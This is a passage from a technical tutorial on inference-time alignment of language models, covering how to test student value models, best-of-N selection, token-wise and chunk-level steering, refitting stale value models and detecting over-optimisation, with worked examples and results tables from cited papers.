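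Low agreement between the student and the teacher on the best answer is a problem only if the student's choice loses much reward. The lost reward is the teacher's reward for its own top answer minus its reward for the student's top answer. It is easiest to read as a share of the gap between the teacher's reward for its top answer and its average reward across the answers. In the earlier comparison of losses, student A chose an answer worth 1.0 when the best was worth 2.0 and the average was 0.63, so it lost 73% of the possible gain.

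When the loss is large, the rank correlation within pools helps to find the cause. If the correlation is high, the mistakes are at the top of the list, and the student needs more near-misses in its training pools or a training loss with more weight on the top. If it is high on training pools but low on new ones, the student needs more training prompts. If it is low on both, the student is too small or its input lacks the necessary information, so a larger model or hidden states from more layers may help.

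Students A and B have the same rank correlation with the teacher, so rank correlation can't replace measuring lost reward. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) studied a different problem, choosing the best vision-language model for a task. It found that, among six selection methods, those that scored better on a ranking measure tended to choose worse models, with a correlation of −0.83.

Accuracy on human pairs also reflects the second gap. If the student is clearly less accurate than the teacher, it has missed something people care about, and more pools or a larger student should help. If both are inaccurate, the developer should add human labels or change the teacher. If the student is more accurate, it has probably averaged out some of the teacher's errors, and the developer should not train it further just to raise agreement with the teacher. The paraphrased pairs used to test the teacher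 are useful here too. *RMGAP* treats consistency across paraphrases as separate from accuracy, since a model can find the best answer and still rank the others differently when the wording changes.

A public benchmark can supplement these pairs. *RewardBench 2* tests whether a scorer can pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues report that scores on it correlate strongly with results in best-of-N selection. But its answers come from 20 models and some human writers, so a good result doesn't show that the student can tell the base model's correct answers from its near-misses.

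The developer should calculate the correlation between score and length within each pool, for both student and teacher, and compare the results with how strongly people favour longer answers in the human pairs. If the student's correlation is stronger than the teacher's, the student is using length as a shortcut, and training on pairs of answers with similar lengths can discourage this. If the two correlations match but people favour long answers less, the labels are at fault, and the developer should refit the length penalty and relabel the pools. The developer should also check the length of the selected answers at the planned N, because a few very long answers can dominate the top scores while barely changing the average correlation.

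The last test varies N from 1 to 64 and plots three averages for the selected answers: the student's score, the teacher's reward and a rating from an outside judge. The judge can be a verifier, a group of people or a reward model that shares neither training data nor a starting model with the teacher. The student's score always rises with N. If the teacher's reward levels off or falls, the student's errors are the cause, and the student needs more data or capacity. If the teacher's reward keeps rising while the judge's rating falls, as in the pool of eight, making the student match the teacher more closely will not help. The developer can then lower N, correct the labels, add a penalty for unusual answers or find another teacher.

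If all three keep rising as N grows, the limit on N is the compute needed to generate more answers. With 300 prompts, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by almost plus or minus 6 points. Comparing two values of N on the same prompts is more precise, but if they differ by only a point or two, the smaller N is the better choice. The N with the highest measured quality may have scored highest partly by chance, so the developer should measure the final gain again on fresh prompts.

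## Steering generation token by token or chunk by chunk

Best-of-N can only choose among complete answers sampled from the base model. If one answer in a thousand is good, 16 samples will nearly always include no good answer. Steering uses the value model's scores while the base model is still generating, so it can produce answers that the base model would rarely generate by itself. It can act on every token or on chunks of a few dozen tokens.

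### Token-wise sampling

At each step the base model gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability p(v). The sampler multiplies this by exp(λ·V(v)), where V(v) is the value of the text so far with v added, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p′(v) = p(v)·exp(λ·V(v)) / Σ_u p(u)·exp(λ·V(u))

Suppose that a film review begins "The acting was" and only three tokens can follow.

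| Token | Base probability | Value | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 20% | 1.0 | 37% | 64% | 98% |
| fine | 50% | 0.5 | 56% | 36% | 2% |
| dull | 30% | −1.0 | 7% | 0% | 0% |

With λ = 1, the multipliers are 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37. The products are 0.54, 0.82 and 0.11, and dividing each by their sum of 1.48 gives the new probabilities. "Fine" remains the most likely because the base model gave it the highest probability. With λ = 10, the base model's probabilities hardly affect the result.

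Only the gaps between values count, so Liu and colleagues subtract the value of the text before the new token, which is the same for every candidate. This is convenient for a log-ratio, because adding one token changes the total by that token's own log-ratio. The multiplier for an implicit reward is then

(π(v)/π_ref(v))^(λβ)

If the tuned policy assigns "great" a probability of 30% and the reference model assigns it 10%, the multiplier is 3 when λβ is 1 and 9 when λβ is 2. One pass through each model gives the multipliers for the whole vocabulary. A value model without a separate output for each token has to score the candidates one at a time.

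### Chunk-level beam search

Chunk-level beam search keeps W partial answers at a time. In each round, the base model uses ordinary sampling to generate K continuations of L tokens for each answer. The value model scores the W·K results, and the search keeps the best W. The search stops extending finished answers but still ranks them against the others. When all W are finished, it returns the highest-scoring one.

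Suppose W = K = 2 and the search has two partial answers, P and Q. If P's extensions score 1.9 and 0.4 and Q's score 1.5 and 1.2, the search keeps one extension of each. If Q's extensions had instead scored 2.1 and 2.0, the search would have kept both and dropped P. A larger W makes the search less likely to drop a good answer because of one weak chunk.

Best-of-N is the special case where W = 1, K = N and each chunk is long enough to hold a whole answer. Shorter chunks make selection much stronger for the same number of generated tokens. Best-of-4 can make an answer at most four times as probable as it is under the base model. With W = 1 and K = 4, choosing among four chunks at each of ten steps can make an answer up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as probable. The upper bound on the KL divergence from the base model rises from 0.64 to 6.4 nats, which best-of-N reaches only when N is about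 1,600.

Chunk search helps only if the scores are good. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Aligning Frozen LLMs by Reinforcement Learning* that, with perfect values, best-of-N needs exponentially more tokens than chunk search to find the best answer equally often. In the ten-round example, the factor is 4⁹, or about 262,000. Their calculation also assumes that all tokens are equally probable, so this factor doesn't indicate the savings in practice. If the value model overrates some kind of text, the search can favor that text in all ten rounds.

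### How often each method calls the scorer

The table counts the work for one 300-token answer. The chunk search uses W = K = 2 and L = 30.

| Method | Tokens written by the base model | Calls to the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 1,200 | 4 |
| Chunk search | 1,200 | 40 |
| Token-wise, log-ratio | 300 | 600 (300 for each model) |
| Token-wise, value model, 20 candidates | 300 | 6,000 |

Scoring calls differ in how many tokens they process. In chunk search, a scorer that stores its earlier computations processes each new token once, for a total of 1,200 tokens, while one that starts from the beginning each round processes 6,600. Applying a log-ratio at every token sends only 300 tokens through each of the two scoring models, but three models have to finish running before each token can be chosen. When Liu and colleagues timed the methods on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model,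 chunk search added little time and the token-wise log-ratio added much more. They suggest that chunk search alone may be more efficient in practice.

Applying a log-ratio token by token also requires all three models to share a vocabulary. The sampler multiplies three lists of probabilities entry by entry, so the entry for "great" has to be in the same position in each list. If the base model treats "unhappy" as one token and the tuned policy splits it into "un" and "happy", the tuned policy's list has no entry for "unhappy" to multiply.

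Chunk scoring avoids the problem because the scorer receives text. It splits the chunk into its own tokens and returns one number, as it would for a finished answer. So the base model can come from another family, or even be a commercial service that returns only text, as long as the service can continue a partial answer.

### Emulated fine-tuning and weak-to-strong search

Token-by-token and chunk-by-chunk steering both existed before anyone compared scorers systematically. Emulated fine-tuning, from the 2023 paper *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, steers token by token with a log-ratio. It multiplies a larger base model's token probabilities by factors computed from a small tuned policy and its reference model. If the reference model is also used as the base model and λβ is 1, the reference probabilities cancel and the output is exactly that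 of the tuned policy. With a larger base model, the product approximates what that model would generate after the same tuning.

*Weak-to-Strong Search*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, uses the same kind of log-ratio to rank chunks. In its controlled experiments, a "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, both labelling the preference pairs and grading the results. The researchers tuned a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on those pairs, then used its log-ratio to steer larger models. The table gives the average gold scores for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), with five-token chunks and the same amount of text generated for each row.

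| W | K | Positive film reviews | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4.61 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.62 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.52 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.36 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 1 | 3.57 | −0.22 |

The last row is equivalent to best-of-16, because a search with K = 1 never drops an answer. Unsteered sampling scored 1.77 on reviews and −0.87 on summaries. With the same scorer and the same number of tokens, chunk search scored higher than best-of-N, but on summaries it did so only when it kept several partial answers. A review becomes positive through individual words, so an early score predicts the final one fairly well. The start of a summary reveals less about its quality, and a search that commits to one opening can end up with a poor one.

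Emulated fine-tuning did best on film reviews, using the most effective of five guidance strengths, but it did worse than chunk search on summaries. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because swapping single words is enough to change the sentiment of a review.

They then tested chat answers on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. The log-ratio came from Zephyr, a published 7-billion-parameter model tuned with DPO, and its untuned version. Guiding generation with it raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 70B Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which is available only as a service, the rate rose from 16.0% to 20.1% with 100-token chunks. Zephyr's own win rate is about 10%, so a model can usefully score text that is better than what it usually writes.

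### Integrated Value Guidance

In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared implicit and explicit scores for steering generation token by token and chunk by chunk. They then combined the best score for each in a method they call Integrated Value Guidance. The implicit score, a log-ratio, adjusts every token as the base model writes, and an explicit value model ranks the chunks.

In the main chat experiment, the log-ratio came from Tulu 2, a published 7-billion-parameter model, before and after DPO. The explicit value model's training targets came from FsfairX, a separate reward model. The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2, with W = K = 2 and 30-token chunks.

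| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.04 | 16.93 | 19.51 | 25.58 |
| Implicit, token-wise | 10.09 | 16.07 | 19.62 | 25.32 |
| Implicit, chunks | 11.96 | 18.57 | 22.77 | 28.62 |
| Explicit, best-of-N | 12.00 | 18.70 | 22.10 | 28.71 |
| Explicit, chunks | 13.76 | 19.32 | 27.50 | 32.49 |
| Explicit chunks and implicit tokens | 16.46 | 20.72 | 26.51 | 33.75 |

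Explicit scores ranked chunks better than implicit ones. This was the clearest result, and it held for all four base models and in a repeat with guides based on Llama 2 7B and the UltraFeedback data.

The claim that implicit scores work better on tokens has weaker support. Token-wise log-ratios clearly helped with film reviews, but alone they barely changed the chat results. They look good mainly by comparison with explicit token-wise steering, which sometimes made results much worse. On Mistral 7B, it lowered an outside reward model's average score from 2.05 to −8.01, though it barely affected either Llama model. Small errors in a value model are harmless when it ranks whole chunks, but when it steers individual tokens with λ = 1, an error of 3 in one token's value multiplies that token's probability by 20.

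Adding token-wise log-ratios to explicit chunk search raised the win rate in five of the eight comparisons across both sets of guides. The largest gain, 2.7 points, was on Llama 2 7B, the model the researchers had used to choose the guidance strength. With 805 prompts, differences of about a point may be due to chance. A developer who already has chunk search working should therefore test whether the two extra models are worth the delay.

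The comparison also changes both the type of scorer and the source of its preferences. The explicit model learned from FsfairX, then one of the best public reward models, while the implicit scores came from Tulu's own tuning. An explicit model fitted to Tulu's log-ratio would have been trained to match Tulu's preferences, and might not have beaten the log-ratio on chunks. The quality of the tuned policy also matters, because stopping its training too early makes the log-ratios weak and noisy.

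For the best-of-N row, N is 16 in one figure caption but 4 in the appendix. N = 4 would make the comparison fair, because chunk search with W = K = 2 generates as many tokens as four full answers. If N was 16, chunk search did better than best-of-N while generating a quarter as many tokens.

### When guide and base model do not suit each other

Steering can only promote text that the base model is fairly likely to write. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this a compatibility problem and study it with summaries that had to balance faithfulness to the source against general quality. They steered one fixed base model with an explicit value model fitted to an explicit reward, and varying the steering strength produced only a narrow range of trade-offs. When they instead built a new base model for each desired balance, by averaging the weights of several tuned models,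 the range was wider and the results were better.

If the base model gives all the good continuations tiny probabilities, raising λ mostly shifts probability among the poor ones. A developer can check for this before steering by sampling 64 answers to each of a few dozen prompts and reading the best ones. If even these are poor, the base model needs a better prompt, further tuning or replacement.

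In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) had an already aligned model choose the next token whenever the base model gave its most probable token less than a set probability. The method used neither log-ratios nor values. They tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and safety, and found that the same kind of guidance can help one pair of models and harm another.

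Qwen models failed on every benchmark when guiding other Qwen models, while Llama and Gemma models succeeded about as often when guiding models from their own family as when guiding models from other families. The overlap between the two models' likely tokens did not predict which pairs would work, although the researchers had suspected mismatched vocabularies as a cause of failure.

The share of replaced tokens was more informative. Pairs in which the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens tended to perform worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks. Gan and colleagues explain that a bad suggestion leads the base model into unfamiliar text, where it becomes uncertain again and triggers another suggestion. But capping replacements at 15% made difficult pairs perform worse, because the cap removed good suggestions as well as bad ones.

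Averaging the two models' probabilities worked better than replacing tokens outright. The guide's weight in the average is roughly its highest token probability divided by the sum of both models' highest probabilities. If the guide's top token has a probability of 60%, the guide's weight is about two thirds when the base model's top token has 30%, but only 40% when it has 90%. Value guidance could similarly lower λ where the value model's estimates are uncertain, though the model would also have to estimate that uncertainty.

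A student should test each new base model separately, even after steering a similar one well. A few hundred prompts are enough to show whether steering causes a large improvement or serious harm.

### Why a value model goes stale

A value model trained on the base model's answers predicts the reward the text would get if the base model finished it without steering. Steering changes how the text is finished, so even a perfectly trained value model can predict the wrong reward.

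In the earlier discussion of unfinished answers, the safe opening has an average value of 1.2 and the risky opening has an average value of 1.0. If the base model chooses each opening half the time, steering with λ = 1 lowers the risky opening's share to 45%.

But steering also makes the good ending more likely after the risky opening, which raises the average reward after that opening to 1.76, as calculated earlier. The risky opening is now the better choice, but the value model still steers generation away from it.

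Steering also produces prefixes that were rare in the value model's training pools, and it favours those that the value model overrates. The value model's errors are therefore more common in steered text than in the data the developer used to test it.

### Refitting on steered text

The remedy is to train a new value model on answers from the steered system. In the example, it would learn 1.76 for the risky opening and 1.2 for the safe one. Zhang and colleagues add the new scores to the old ones instead of replacing them. The totals are then 2.76 and 2.4, and the risky opening's share rises to 59%.

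They add the scores because each round takes the previous steered policy as its starting point. That policy is already the base model's probabilities times exp(λ₁·V₁), so steering it with a new value model gives

p(v)·exp(λ₁·V₁(v) + λ₂·V₂(v))

The base model's weights never change, but every round adds another value model that must run during generation. The researchers found that two or three were usually enough.

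The procedure starts with ordinary answers from the base model. Their scores come from an explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback rather than from a log-ratio, and a value model learns to predict the final score from every prefix. Chunk search with that value model produces new answers, the same reward model scores them, and the next value model learns from them. At deployment, the value models' combined predictions guide the search, and the reward model picks the final answer from the finished candidates.

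The value models had about 7 billion parameters. The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. Chunk search used W = K = 4 and 16-token chunks, so it generated as many tokens as best-of-16.

| Method | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.71 | 43.11 |
| Best-of-16, implicit | 35.25 | 44.45 |
| Weak-to-strong search | 36.20 | 45.37 |
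| Best-of-16, explicit | 39.61 | 47.45 |
| One value model | 41.06 | 49.00 |
| Two value models | 42.20 | 49.75 |
| Three value models | 43.11 | 49.77 |

Most of the improvement over the base model came from the first value model. Refitting added about two points for the smaller base model and less than one for the larger, a modest gain given that it required two more rounds of sampling and training and two more models to run.

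Fresh prefixes may not have caused the gain, because each round also added training data and another model to average over. More data alone can raise the win rate. Increasing the first value model's training set from 1,024 to 8,192 examples raised its win rate against best-of-16 on 200 prompts from 49% to 60%. A fair test of refitting would compare the second value model with one trained on the same number of additional base-model answers.

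However, there is some direct evidence of staleness. When the search considered more candidates per round, the first value model performed relatively poorly, and later ones corrected this. The researchers blame limited training data, but a stronger search also moves further from the text the first model was trained on.

Two of their other findings are useful for any chunk search. With 1,024 or 2,048 training examples, 32- or 64-token chunks usually worked better than 16-token ones, because a weak value model needs more text to tell candidates apart. With 8,192 examples, the shortest chunks were best. Grouping identical candidates, so that copies of one chunk could not fill all the places, raised the score against best-of-N from 56% to 64% on the 200 prompts. A reward model judged the comparisons, and ties counted as half a win.

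A developer with a log-ratio teacher can follow the same steps, using the teacher to label the steered answers. The developer also needs to test the teacher on these answers, because the student may have steered generation towards ones that the teacher scores too highly. If the teacher's scores on them no longer match the judgments of people or a verifier, refitting will reinforce the teacher's errors in the student.

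### Choosing a method

Best-of-N is the sensible starting point. It needs only a scorer for finished answers, works with any base model that returns text, and can generate answers in parallel. It also avoids scoring errors on unfinished text.

Lin and Zhang's results in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) show that advantage. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an explicit Skywork reward model of the same size, which its developers had trained on finished answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged helpfulness. The times are for 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark.

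| Method | Helpfulness | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 8.03 | 44.1% | not given |
| Token-wise search | 8.12 | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| Chunk search | 8.39 | 51.2% | 1,860 |
| Best-of-64 | 8.67 | 52.5% | 1,293 |

Best-of-64 gave better results than either search and took less time. Zhang and colleagues trained value models specifically for prefixes and found that chunk search gave better results than best-of-16. The two experiments differ in several other ways, but the quality of the prefix scores most likely explains the disagreement. Chunk search is worth its extra complexity only if the student has scored prefixes accurately in a test.

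With such a student, chunk search suits long answers and tasks where good answers are too rare for best-of-N to find. W = K = 2 with 30-token chunks is a first setting that needs little compute. The developer can then try shorter chunks if the student is reliable early in an answer, or a larger W if promising openings often lead to bad answers. For a base model behind a paid service, chunks of about 100 tokens limit how often the service must reprocess the prompt.

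Token-wise steering suits changes of tone or word choice, especially in short answers. It generates only one answer, so the user can see text immediately, whereas best-of-N must finish every candidate first. It requires access to the base model's probabilities. A log-ratio from a small pair of models with the same vocabulary is the safer guide, and a student should have one output per vocabulary token to keep the number of calls manageable. Steering only at uncertain tokens, as in the entropy-gated method described earlier, further reduces computation.

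### Signs that λ is too high

Small changes to each token add up quickly. In the film-review example, λ = 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.18 nats at one step. Even an average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 6 nats over 300 tokens, more than the 4.55-nat limit for best-of-256. The sampler already has the probabilities before and after steering, so it can calculate this total exactly. If best-of-N on the same task began to lose quality at N = 64, or about 3 nats, a steered answer at 20 nats is suspect.

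Other signs are visible in the text. Phrases repeat, samples for the same prompt become almost identical, or answers drift towards one length or one stock opening. The base model may also assign the steered text a very low probability, even though each word looked acceptable when the sampler chose it. Another warning sign is steering that changes the most probable token at a large share of steps. The 20% figure from Gan and colleagues concerns a different method, but it is a reasonable point to start reading the output closely.

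The most reliable check is the over-optimisation test for best-of-N, with λ varied instead of N. The developer can have an outside judge rate about 200 answers with λ at 0, then at a small value such as 0.1, and keep doubling λ until the ratings start to fall. Chunk search has no λ when one value model ranks the candidates, because only the order of the scores matters. Its strength depends on W, K and L, so the equivalent of lowering λ is to consider fewer candidates per round or use longer chunks.
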